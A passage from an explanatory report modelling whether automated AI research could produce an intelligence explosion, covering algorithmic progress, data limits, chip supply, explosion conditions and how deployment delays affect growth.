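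They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the networks that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy standard of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend gives an advantage of about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017 and more than 350 times at those of 2023. The Chinchilla correction and the smaller improvements bring the total gain to 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, both of which give larger gains as training runs grow.

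Algorithmic progress could continue even if compute stopped growing. A laboratory that had owned a 2023-sized cluster all along would have received the full benefit of the Transformer as soon as it adopted the design. But the Transformer's advantage more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2023 solely because training runs grew. Standard estimates count that gain as research output, so estimates of r from those years are probably too high for a laboratory with a fixed cluster.

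Gundlach and colleagues give an extreme example of the same problem. A series of ever larger Transformers with one fixed improvement appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs. The same series is always exactly twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so its rate of progress relative to them is zero.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 calculations, and fewer than 10^17 for LSTMs, while the conclusions concern training runs of up to 10^23. Over five orders of magnitude, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the difference in slopes by 25% either way, but the exact multiples could change a great deal.

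Cunningham and colleagues show how scale dependence could stop a loop altogether. In place of capability C = A × T, where T is training compute, they consider

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100. Raising the software level from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, just as in the simple account. If the software level rises further to 1,000, capability stays at T² because the cluster is too small to use the better algorithms. Only more chips can increase it. Automated researchers could keep finding better algorithms at an accelerating rate without improving the models a laboratory could train.

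Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the limit would hold. Laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. No one could test or profit from a design that needed a thousand times more chips than existed. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have good reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change.

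We can't tell from history whether such a search would succeed, because compute has grown throughout the period covered by the data. In Gundlach and colleagues' study, the improvements that work equally well at any scale together give only about a 2.6-fold gain at 2023 levels. That is small for a decade of research, but few people were looking specifically for such improvements. More recent experience is somewhat more encouraging. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the preceding year although training compute grew little, and attributes this mainly to better training data.

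## Data

Epoch AI's explanation suggests that the loop could keep running despite a shortage of chips if better training data can improve models on a fixed cluster and AI progress also increases the supply of good data.

In the diagrams of Cunningham and colleagues, experiment compute feeds research, while data feeds AI capabilities directly, as training compute does. A laboratory that is short of data can still find better algorithms, but each of them does less for its models. The Chinchilla scaling law shows why. It is a formula for a language model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text:

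loss = c + a/N^u + b/D^v

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants. No model can remove c, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose the other two terms are 0.1 each. With a fixed stock of text, unlimited compute would shrink the parameter term to zero but leave the data term at 0.1, so it could at most halve the avoidable loss. As a laboratory approaches that limit, a better algorithm adds less to capability and the loop weakens.

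Data can also strengthen the loop if better AI raises output and some of that output pays for more data. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, this path adds the product of two elasticities to a total that has to exceed one. If 1% more capability raised a company's revenue by 0.5%, and 1% more data raised capability by 0.2%, the path would add 0.1. They found almost no estimates of what laboratories spend on data, so the real figure is unknown. They also assume that 1% more output makes data accumulate 1% faster, which is reasonable for only some kinds of data.

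### Human text and algorithms that stretch it

The existing stock of human text is a fixed input. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, expect training compute to outgrow it, so developers will have to train on the same text several times. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of model parameters times the number of training tokens, and the Chinchilla rule increases both at about the same rate. If compute grows fourfold a year, a laboratory that follows the rule needs twice as much text each year as the year before.

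Better algorithms can get more out of a fixed stock of text. Xu and colleagues trained small models on ordinary text and, at the same time, on copies with random words hidden, which makes it harder for a model to memorize passages. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. If the need for text doubles every year, that gain covers four and a half months of growth. The researchers also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones, whereas the Chinchilla formula implies that it hurts them equally.

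Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that repeating the same training text does harm beyond a certain point, and that the compute is then better used to train a larger model. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a function that converts reused text into an equivalent amount of fresh text. With such a function, a fixed stock of text could be treated like a fixed chip cluster, whose effective size grows as software improves.

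The growth rate of the effective stock is disputed. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, letting both parameters and data become more effective each year. They attributed 16.8% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3 to better use of data and 2.1% to better use of parameters, with larger models and datasets accounting for the rest. Better use of data contributed about seven or eight times as much as better use of parameters in all twelve of their comparisons, but this consistency is weak support because the comparisons share the same two fitted rates of progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite the result as a reason to think data will not become a bottleneck.

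The inference is shaky because Ho and colleagues could not tell whether algorithms had become better at using data or the data itself had improved. In a later Epoch AI post, Ho called the result weak evidence because the uncertainty was very large and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

Later work attributes more of the progress to data. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues from experience in the field that better data has a much larger effect than most new algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tests this with small models, combining a typical public training recipe and a typical public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest scale tested, the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together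 they cut it by a factor of only about 15, based on the combined yearly rate of 1.57, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44. This suggests that better data provides much of the same gain as better recipes.

These results fit with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who traced most of the efficiency gain to the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction. The comparison here excludes both gains because the 2019 recipe was already a Transformer and the experiments chose the best balance of model size and data for every combination. Among later changes, data seems to have mattered most, at least at small scale. Large models may gain less from careful data selection because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

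Most of the improvement in these collections came from better filtering of the same web pages. Automated researchers could probably speed that up, since they can try a filter, train a small model and check its score. But the stock of text is finite, and a laboratory that discards most of its text has to repeat the rest more often in training. The historical record does not separate the gains from filtering, which mostly makes better use of the existing text, from the gains from algorithms that learn more from each page and so increase the effective supply.

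### Data that laboratories buy or generate

Expert work is accumulable in the sense that money buys more of it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and that Surge AI, which sells such data, had more than $1 billion in revenue. At $200 an hour, $1 billion buys five million hours, or about 2,500 people working full time for a year. It is easy to find that many programmers, but in a field with only a few thousand specialists, a second $1 billion would mostly raise their pay. As with researchers, the industry as a whole reaches this limit sooner than a single company does.

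Purchased data also complicates estimates of r, the returns to research. These estimates measure research effort by counting staff, papers or tests. If some of the progress came from data purchases that grew faster than these counts, the true r is lower than estimated.

An hour of an expert's work is more useful when it produces something reusable. Laboratories now buy reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and a program grades the result. Once a grader exists, any number of model copies can practice against it. Cunningham and colleagues think that the supply of this kind of data may be easier to increase with spending than the supply of well-filtered text, and that AI systems could help design the environments.

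Whether AI progress increases the supply of model-generated data depends on the cost of checking it. If an attempt costs g to generate and v to check, and a fraction p of attempts is usable, each usable example costs (g + v)/p. The table uses invented prices and assumes one attempt in ten is usable.

| | Generating | Checking | Cost per usable example | After generation costs halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
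| Code, checked by running tests | $1 | $0.01 | $10.10 | $5.10 |
| Legal advice, checked by a lawyer | $1 | $50 | $510 | $505 |

When better software halves the cost of running a model, the same budget buys almost twice as much checked code but only 1% more checked legal advice. The accumulable share of the weight is about 99% for the code data and about 2% for the legal data. The legal data contains just as much machine work as the code, but its supply depends on lawyers' hours.

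Checking matters because generation alone mostly passes on what a model can already do. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but notes that distillation does not let a laboratory reach higher capabilities than before with the same compute. A reliable check adds information the model lacked about which of its attempts were right. It cannot help on problems the model never solves, since p is then zero.

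Epoch AI raises the possibility that better environments alone could produce a software explosion. A commenter on its newsletter objected that by the time AI research is fully automated, laboratories will already have spent tens of billions of dollars on environments for every kind of office work. If so, the easiest gains will be gone. Even then, the supply of environments might or might not grow fast enough to offset these diminishing returns.

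### Data from deployment

Data from deployed AI systems grows with use. A company that makes self-driving cars collects data in proportion to the distance its cars travel, and adding AI researchers does not increase the data from a day's driving. Better software increases the supply mainly by getting more people to use the cars. Some data also takes time to produce. If a medical treatment takes six months to show its effect, a developer gets two rounds of results a year, however many patients take part.

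Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, build a model of a whole economy around this kind of data. An earlier version dates from 2025. The economy consists of many tasks, and either people or capital (machines and the AI systems that run on them) can do each one. Doing a task produces data about it, and the data makes capital more productive at that task:

productivity of capital = f × D^η

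Here D is the data gathered so far, f measures how useful data is for the task, and η (eta) lies between zero and one, so returns diminish. Firms automate a task once capital can do it more cheaply than people.

Suppose first that the amount of capital is fixed. If tasks cannot easily replace one another, demand draws capital into tasks with little data, because they are bottlenecks. Work on those tasks then produces the missing data, and automation eventually spreads to nearly all tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks exceeds 1/η (5 when η is 0.2), and tasks differ enough in how well they use data, capital instead concentrates in tasks that already have plenty of data, and people keep some tasks permanently. The second outcome does not occur if data from each task helps every other task, directly or through a chain of related tasks.

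Even if automation is eventually complete, its late stages are slow. The share of tasks that people do falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. With η at 0.2 the exponent is −1/4, so halving the remaining share takes fifteen times as long as the time already elapsed. Farboodi and colleagues also find that markets generally gather the wrong mix of data, because a firm choosing what to produce ignores the value of its data to everyone else. When tasks are hard to replace, markets gather too little data on the tasks that most need it.

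Growth becomes explosive when capital can accumulate too. The reason is easiest to see if all tasks are alike, capital does all the work and f is 1. Output is then K·D^η, where K is the amount of capital. Data grows by as much as the economy produces, so

dD/dt = K·D^η

With K fixed, the exponent on D is below one and growth fizzles. At η = 0.2, each doubling of the data takes 74% longer than the last. Now let people invest a constant fraction of output in new capital, and ignore wear and tear. Capital and data then grow in proportion to each other, which puts another D on the right-hand side:

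dD/dt = k·D^(1+η)

where k is a constant. The exponent is now 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and data and output reach infinity in finite time. Any positive η is enough, however steeply returns diminish. Farboodi and colleagues prove the result with wear and tear included, and with households that choose how much to save.

The explosion depends on productivity rising without limit as data accumulates. To motivate this, Farboodi and colleagues treat productivity as the inverse of an AI model's loss, which they call a substantial assumption, and leave out the part of the loss that no data can remove. Restoring that part makes productivity level off, so η in effect falls to zero, the exponent falls to one, and growth is exponential at best. Their model also assumes that every task yields useful records from the start. They acknowledge that companies pay people to produce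 data separately for tasks that AI cannot yet do. They expect this "cold start" problem to be temporary, but in a variant of the model with a minimum level of competence, the data needed to begin is proportional to that minimum raised to the power 1/η. At η = 0.2, doubling the minimum requires 32 times as much data.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI may improve very unevenly because data is much easier to produce where results are easy to check. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, only narrow capabilities, those that help find better algorithms, feed back into research, so a shortage of data for broad capabilities does not slow the feedback loop.

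A shortage of data can still stop the loop from reaching the rest of the economy. Broad capabilities accelerate only if the total feedback plus the superelasticity exceeds one. The superelasticity is the percentage by which the response of broad capabilities to better software changes when the software level rises by 1%. Suppose the total feedback is 1.2, so software accelerates, but the superelasticity is −0.3 because data is running short and broad capabilities respond less and less to better software. The sum is 0.9, so growth in broad capabilities slows down while software progress speeds up.

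Many research skills, such as making a model run faster, are easy to check, as are mathematics and most coding. Negotiating a contract or managing a hospital ward has no quick test, so data for these skills must come from experts or from deployment. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad ones.

The division is less clear inside a laboratory than in the model. Choosing which idea to pursue is part of AI research, and it may take months and a large training run to find out whether the choice was good. If this judgment needs scarce data, the shortage slows the narrow loop too. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that agents may do well on benchmarks and still fall short at major breakthroughs.

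They also describe how narrow progress could turn into broad progress. An AI system working to improve a benchmark score might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning after deployment. The supply of expert hours and real-world records would be no larger, but a model would need far less of either.

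## Chips and the output that pays for them

With a fixed stock of chips, only better software and better data can drive a loop. In practice, companies design better chips and build more of them every year, and AI systems could do part of that work or earn the money to pay for it. A loop that would fizzle on today's chips might therefore explode if the boundary includes making chips.

### Three boundaries

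*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three boundaries, each wider than the last. The narrowest covers software, with AI systems doing all the research and engineering of AI laboratories while hardware stays the same. The second adds chip technology, the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Existing factories then produce better chips. The widest adds chip production, with robots mining the materials and building and running the factories, so the number of chips grows as well.

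The table gives their rough odds that progress accelerates once AI does all the work inside a boundary, and the factor by which effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits.

| Boundary | Newest loop accelerates by itself | All loops together accelerate | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% | 10^12 |
| Software and chip technology | 65% | 75% | 10^18 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | 80% | 90% | 10^23 |

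The odds leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. For chip technology, they are based on history, where each doubling of all hardware research inputs led to roughly five doublings of the calculations a dollar buys. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect fewer doublings when only cognitive work doubles, but still more than one. For chip production, they argue that doubling the number of robots doubles the number of robots they can build, so any improvement in the robots would push the loop above the threshold. The argument leaves out the scarcity of raw materials, although they note that innovation has historically more than made up for it.

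The odds also imply that the two loops would tend to fail together. If the doubts about software and chip technology were unrelated, the chance that at least one loop accelerated by itself would be 82%, already higher than the 75% estimate for both loops combined.

A narrow boundary around software alone and a wide one that includes chips can give opposite forecasts for the same world. In one scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold before progress slows, and explosions that include hardware follow later. Better chips would then also allow further software progress, because some algorithms work well only on the new designs or need more compute.

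### Better chips and more chips

A chip design is nonrival, like a training algorithm, but chips are capital. Each one uses up silicon, machine time and electricity. Chip quality therefore depends mainly on research and the chip stock mainly on investment, though a better manufacturing process can also let the same factories make more chips.

A better algorithm can run on every existing chip, but a better design improves only the chips that factories have yet to make. This asymmetry is explicit in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of how AI automation affects the economy. Its equation for effective compute, C, is

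dC/dt = C·g_S − δC + I·H·S

Here S is the software level and g_S is its growth rate, δ is the share of chips that wear out or become obsolete each year (about 30%), I is investment in new chips, and H is the amount of computation a dollar of new hardware provides. Software growth multiplies all of C, while H appears only in the last term.

Suppose a new chip design suddenly doubles the calculations a dollar buys. After a year, a laboratory that buys only enough chips to replace old ones has 26% more compute than it would have had. A laboratory whose stock was already growing 2.5-fold a year has about 70% more, because it bought most of its chips after the design appeared. In either case, doubling the software level would have doubled effective compute immediately.

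Chip quality also depends on the job. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure is newer and accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as calculation speed. The chips that supply AI labor may therefore be improving faster than standard figures suggest, without a matching gain for experiments that depend mostly on raw calculation.

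### A condition for explosive growth

The innovation-network model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues combines software, chip quality, the chip stock and the rest of the economy in a single test. Growth is explosive if

f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

Each f is the share of a sector's work that AI does. The sectors are software research (S), hardware research (H), research that raises productivity in the rest of the economy (A, which does not mean the software level here), and the production of ordinary goods and services (Y). Each r is the returns to research in its sector, and α is the weight of capital in output.

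The condition follows from a few growth rates. Write g for a growth rate and K for capital, including chips, and hold the number of people constant. Effective compute is the software level times chip quality times the number of chips, so

g_C = g_S + g_H + g_K

AI labor grows as fast as effective compute. If AI does a share f_S of software research, research effort there grows at f_S·g_C, and over the long run technology grows r times as fast as research effort:

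g_S = r_S·f_S·g_C

g_H = r_H·f_H·g_C

g_A = r_A·f_A·g_C

Output grows because of better technology, more capital and more AI labor:

g_Y = g_A + α·g_K + (1−α)·f_Y·g_C

If people invest a constant share of output, capital grows as fast as output. Setting g_Y equal to g_K and solving gives

g_K = g_A/(1−α) + f_Y·g_C

Putting the growth rates of software, chip quality and capital into the first equation gives

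g_C = (f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α))·g_C

The sum in brackets is the total feedback, so growth accelerates if it is above one.

The software and hardware terms are purely technological, since better software and better chips directly supply more AI labor. The other two terms depend on output. AI workers in production raise output, and part of the extra output pays for chips. Research in the rest of the economy also helps pay for chips by raising productivity and therefore output, but its effect is multiplied because some of the extra output pays for capital, which raises output again. With α at 0.4, this feedback multiplies the original gain by 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

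### The condition in numbers

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues set r_S at 1, r_H at 5, r_A at 0.32 and labor's share of output at 0.6. The r_H of 5 corresponds to the β of 0.2 for chip density, and the r_A of 0.32 is the estimate for the US economy that Erdil and Besiroglu also use. The table compares full automation of software research alone with the same case plus 5% automation in the other three sectors.

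| Term | Software research only | Plus 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Software research, f_S·r_S | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hardware research, f_H·r_H | 0 | 0.25 |
| Other research, f_A·r_A/(1−α) | 0 | 0.03 |
| Production, f_Y | 0 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Software alone would keep AI progress at a steady exponential rate, exactly at the threshold for explosive growth. Any contribution from the other sectors would push it past that threshold. Three quarters of that contribution comes from hardware research, where returns are highest. The output that pays for more chips supplies less than a quarter, because AI is doing only a small part of the economy's work.

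Growth can also explode with no sector fully automated. AI would have to do 20% of hardware research if it did nothing else, 17% of both software and hardware research, or 13% of the work in all four sectors. Full automation of production and general research would give a total of 1.53, even with no contribution from software or chip design.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated the case with 5% automation outside software, using a simple model calibrated to trends in AI progress. The simulation reaches a singularity, where the equations give infinite growth, within six years. Real growth would have to slow before then, but it could first use up much of the room shown in the first table.

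The thresholds look suspiciously low given what AI can already do. If completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, as OpenAI's agents did in October 2026, meant that AI did 46% of software research, AI would have to do only 11% of hardware research for growth to become explosive. But Cunningham and colleagues, who measure the loop through productivity, estimate that it is still too weak to sustain itself. The most likely explanation is that AI labor's weight in research does not equal the share of tasks it completes, particularly when people still choose and check the work.

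### Weak points in the calculation

The software return of 1 comes from computer chess, where Erdil and colleagues' central estimate was 0.83. If r_S is 0.83, the total with 5% automation elsewhere falls to 1.16, which is still enough for an explosion. The total drops below one if r_S is under about 0.67, a value well inside the ranges researchers give for AI software.

The condition also treats software research as pure labor once AI does all of it. Ho and Whitfill's estimate gives experiments two thirds of the weight. Suppose better chips and more chips bring more experiments but better software does not. Let x be the combined growth rate of chip quality and the chip stock. With r_S at 1,

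g_S = g_C/3 + 2x/3

Since g_C = g_S + x, software grows at 1.5x and effective compute at 2.5x. With 5% automation outside software, hardware grows at 0.33·g_C, so the feedback is 2.5 × 0.33, or about 0.82. This is below 1, so growth fizzles. Slightly more than 6% automation outside software would be enough to restore the explosion. Widening the boundary has a large effect here because it makes experiment compute accumulable, so a laboratory can run more experiments by improving its chips even when better software doesn't allow more.

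A more serious limitation is that the baseline has no bottlenecks. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, so adding AI labor to 5% of hardware research keeps speeding up all of it. A hundredfold increase in AI labor would raise hardware research effort by 26%, and a millionfold increase would double it. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling formula for partly automated research gives a maximum increase of 11%, however much AI labor there is. The 0.25 that hardware research adds to the total would then shrink toward zero as AI labor became abundant.

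Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough, a condition that applies to the human share of research in each sector. Their mathematics is correct, but the result then requires more than a small, constant amount of automation outside software. AI has to keep taking over the work of chip engineers, who use physical laboratories and often pass on their expertise without writing it down.

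The hardware return of 5 may also be too high, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill caution. It comes from increasing every hardware research input, including equipment and test production, and returns should fall as chips approach physical limits. Halving r_H would leave the total with 5% automation at 1.20 but would double the threshold for hardware research alone to 40%.

### Land and other fixed factors

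Output also depends on inputs that AI cannot make more of, such as land and some natural resources. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that giving a fixed factor a weight of 10% in output has only a small effect. Suppose the 10% comes out of labor's share, which falls from 0.6 to 0.5 while capital's stays at 0.4. The production term becomes f_Y × 0.5/0.6, because AI workers now account for less of output. With 5% automation outside software, the total falls from 1.33 to 1.32.

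The effect is small because most of the feedback does not pass through ordinary output. Software and chip design, where land has no direct weight, supply 1.25 of the 1.33. A loop that ran on production alone would be far more vulnerable. Full automation of production, with no research anywhere, gives a total of exactly one, the case of robots building robots. The 10% fixed factor lowers that total to 0.83, and growth dies out, as it does in Rebelo's model when land is essential for making capital. Full automation of general research could restore growth by adding 0.53.

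These calculations assume that the factor's weight stays at 10%. If factories cannot do without electricity or water and the supply does not grow, that weight rises, and the shortage can eventually cap the chip stock. The software and chip-quality loops would still run under such a cap, but a new design would spread only as fast as factories replaced old chips.

### The cost of expanding quickly

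The explosion condition takes no account of how hard it is to spend a sudden increase in income on chips. In *GATE*, the price of new compute depends on how fast the economy is trying to add it. Let x be the compute added in a year as a multiple of the existing stock. Relative to the price for a slow expansion, the average cost of each added unit is

((1 + a·x)^χ − 1)/(χ·a·x)

where a sets the size of the adjustment cost and χ (chi) sets how steeply it rises. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2, citing the specialized equipment and long construction times of chip factories. With a at 1 and χ at 3, adding half the existing stock in a year costs 1.6 times the normal price per unit, doubling the stock costs 2.3 times, and tripling it costs 4.3 times.

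At high growth rates, total cost rises with x^χ, so the growth rate of the chip stock rises only with the χth root of spending. With χ at 3, doubling a very fast growth rate takes about eight times as much spending relative to the stock. These adjustment costs slow an explosion but cannot prevent one by themselves, because if a quantity rises without limit, so does its cube root.

Physical limits can stop this growth. Usable compute in GATE levels off at 2×10^38 calculations a year, roughly what seven quadrillion of Nvidia's H100 chips could do. Epoch AI derived the figure by assuming that computing could use 1% of the solar energy Earth receives, at the highest efficiency conceivable for chips of the current type. Software and chip quality also have ceilings, and their growth slows steadily as they approach them. When either has gone through half the doublings between its starting level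 and its ceiling, it improves half as fast as the research alone would imply.

GATE also differs in letting AI's share of the work rise with effective compute, once that passes a threshold, instead of fixing it at 5%. If the threshold is five orders of magnitude below the compute needed for full automation, and AI does 5% of tasks at the start, each tenfold increase in compute automates another 19% of all tasks. The model treats tasks as complements, so it relies on this growing share where the baseline of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues relies on unlimited substitution.

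Investment is also a choice in GATE, made by a hypothetical planner who divides output between consumption and investment to maximize the value of consumption over time. The planner buys chips only while the automation they bring is worth the cost. Research input is measured in money, with no separate count of people or AI systems, so all of it is accumulable by assumption. Epoch AI suggests lowering λ to represent human bottlenecks. This affects growth in the same way as multiplying λ by the accumulable share, but it doesn't identify which input is holding research back.

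### Fast growth from outside the loop

Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chips are already part of the loop only if their supply would have been smaller had AI improved less, and we can't tell that from the growth rate alone.

Even a fixed input can produce rapid progress if it grows this fast. Ho and Whitfill estimate an r of 0.95 and a weight of two thirds on compute for OpenAI. With those values, a laboratory with a constant human staff and no AI researchers would improve its software about 1.8-fold a year, without any loop, if its compute grew 2.5-fold a year because of factories that chipmakers had planned anyway.

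The actual growth in chips came from higher spending and more performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025, after inflation. Combining this with the estimated growth in computing power, which covers a slightly different period, suggests that spending grew about 1.7-fold a year and that gains in performance per dollar account for a little under half of the total growth. Engineers designed most of those chips before AI systems could do much of the work, so these gains came largely from outside the loop, although AI revenue may have paid for bigger design teams.

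Spending on chips responds to AI progress. The computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, in a surge that Epoch AI places after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and that was led by Nvidia's H100. Chips were evidently accumulable to some degree. But annual growth has since fallen to 2.5-fold even though AI has improved greatly, and a loop strong enough to accelerate would tend to raise the growth rate. The evidence is weak either way. The 2023 surge may have been a single jump in demand as companies discovered what the models could do, and Epoch AI suggests that any further slowing since 2024 may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

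For the next few quarters, better software would probably raise the price of chips more than their number, because demand already exceeds what the factories can supply. A single company can still accumulate chips by taking a larger share. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing faster than the world's supply of new chips, so at least part of its growth has to come from a larger share of that supply. That part adds no chips to the industry as a whole.

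Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier models, so the leading laboratories have some room to expand in this way. Once they have used up that room, total AI compute has to grow. AI companies' capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that building compute faster would require dramatic changes in the economy. At 1.7-fold growth a year, spending would exceed current world output in about nine years. Long before that, chip spending could keep growing at this pace only if output also grew much faster, and in the explosion condition that means AI doing far more than 5% of the work outside software.

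## Time, and how long an input stays fixed

If better software raised an AI company's revenue tomorrow, its cluster would be the same size next week. Within a few months the company might have bought chips that a competitor would otherwise have used, and within a few years there might be more chip factories. Compute is therefore fixed over a week but accumulable over a decade. Chan and colleagues focus on software partly because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

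The test of accumulability compared two worlds after one year, but the reasoning holds for other intervals too. Whether an input is accumulable depends on how long it takes to respond to better AI relative to how long one round of the loop takes. An input that responds in three years is accumulable for a loop that takes five, because each round begins with more of it. If the loop takes three months, the same input stays fixed for twelve rounds, and progress may have ended by then.

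A company that starts building a chip factory on the day AI research becomes fully automated might take three years to finish it. In the example where each doubling of the software level takes 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months, so the factory plays no part in the explosion. If each doubling instead takes 15% longer than the last, software will have doubled only five times when the factory opens, and its chips will speed up the later doublings. The boundary therefore includes the factory only in the slower case. Widening the boundary from software to chip technology and then to chip production adds inputs that respond more slowly at each step.

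### Generation time

Ord uses "generation time", a term from the study of populations and epidemics, for the time it takes to go once round the loop. This time is zero in the growth equations used so far, because better software improves the AI researchers instantly. Ord argues that this assumption makes a vertical asymptote, where the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, look easier to reach than it is.

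The argument starts with equations that have no delay. If dA/dt = f(A), a small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach any level is the sum of these small times, the integral of 1/f(A). For dA/dt = A², the sum stays finite however high A goes, and there is an asymptote. Now consider

dA/dt = A log A

Starting from A = e (about 2.7), the time needed to reach a level A is log(log A), which rises very slowly but without limit. A is about 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and 530 million after three. It eventually grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. Ord suggests that such an equation could hold if A counts AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. But if ideas get harder to find, growth could easily fall outside this narrow range, so the case would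 be little more than a curiosity if loops had no delays.

Delays make time much more important. Suppose each AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can start on the next one. If every generation takes six months, only finitely many generations fit between today and any later date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A cannot reach infinity by that date, however fast the gains grow.

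An asymptote therefore requires generations to shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them take a finite total time. Halving the length each time is enough, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 2. Shrinking to a half, then a third, then a quarter of the first generation's length is too slow, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. Ord proves that an asymptote occurs exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one. So the gains need not grow, since adding the same amount in every generation gives an infinite sum, but even enormous gains cannot produce an asymptote if the generations shrink too slowly.

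The table compares three invented laboratories. Each starts with a software level of 1, and its first generation takes six months and doubles that level. In the first laboratory, every generation takes six months, but the second multiplies the software level by 4, the third by 8, and so on. In the other two, every generation doubles the software level and takes 80% as long as the one before. In the third laboratory, no generation can take less than a month.

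| Month | Six-month generations, growing gains | Shrinking generations | Shrinking, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 128 | 128 |
| 29 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 4,096 |
| 30 | 32,768 | infinite | 8,192 |
| 36 | 2.1 million | | 524,288 |

The first laboratory has eight times the software level of the others at month 24 but never reaches infinity. The second has smaller gains but reaches infinity in month 30. The third follows the second until its generations reach their minimum length, around month 26, and then grows exponentially, doubling once a month. Ord thinks a path like the third is quite plausible, with growth speeding up to a fast but steady machine pace, then levelling off as the technology nears its limits.

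Ord's distinction also matters for interpreting the data, because an outsider who sees only faster doublings can't tell whether a laboratory is heading for an asymptote. The first laboratory is not, yet its average doubling time falls from six months to three, then to two, and eventually toward zero, while its generation time stays fixed. Ord proposes requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training.

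### How fast a loop with a fixed delay can grow

The same conclusion holds for the idea equation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, assume that an improvement reaches the AI researchers only after a deployment delay D, while the difficulty of new ideas depends on the software level now:

dA/dt = δ (C·A(t−D))^λ A(t)^(1−β)

Writing B for A^β turns this into

dB/dt = k·B(t−D)^r, where k = βδC^λ

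The speed of progress now depends only on what B was D months ago. For the next D months those values are already settled and finite, so B can rise only by a finite amount. The same is true of every later stretch of D months, so B never reaches infinity, whatever r is.

Growth still speeds up if r is above one. In the long run, log A is multiplied by r in every period of length D. Using the r of 1.39 from Chan and colleagues' example and a delay D of three months, Li and colleagues calculate that log A doubles about every 6.4 months. Each doubling squares the software level, so a hundredfold improvement becomes a ten-thousandfold one. With the same values but no delay, the calculated software level becomes infinite after about a year and a half.

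A fixed delay therefore removes the asymptote but doesn't change the threshold for acceleration. It rules out an intelligence explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' strict sense, but the growth rate can still keep rising.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives the same limit from a more general model. It takes the effect of better AI on later research productivity, keeps only the part that survives testing, training and deployment, and divides it by the rate at which research gets harder. In the equation above, with nothing lost on the way, this ratio is λ/β, or r. If the ratio is above one, a small extra gain in capability grows from one development cycle to the next. A bigger staff or more chips make it grow faster, but its growth rate can never exceed

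ln(ratio)/delay

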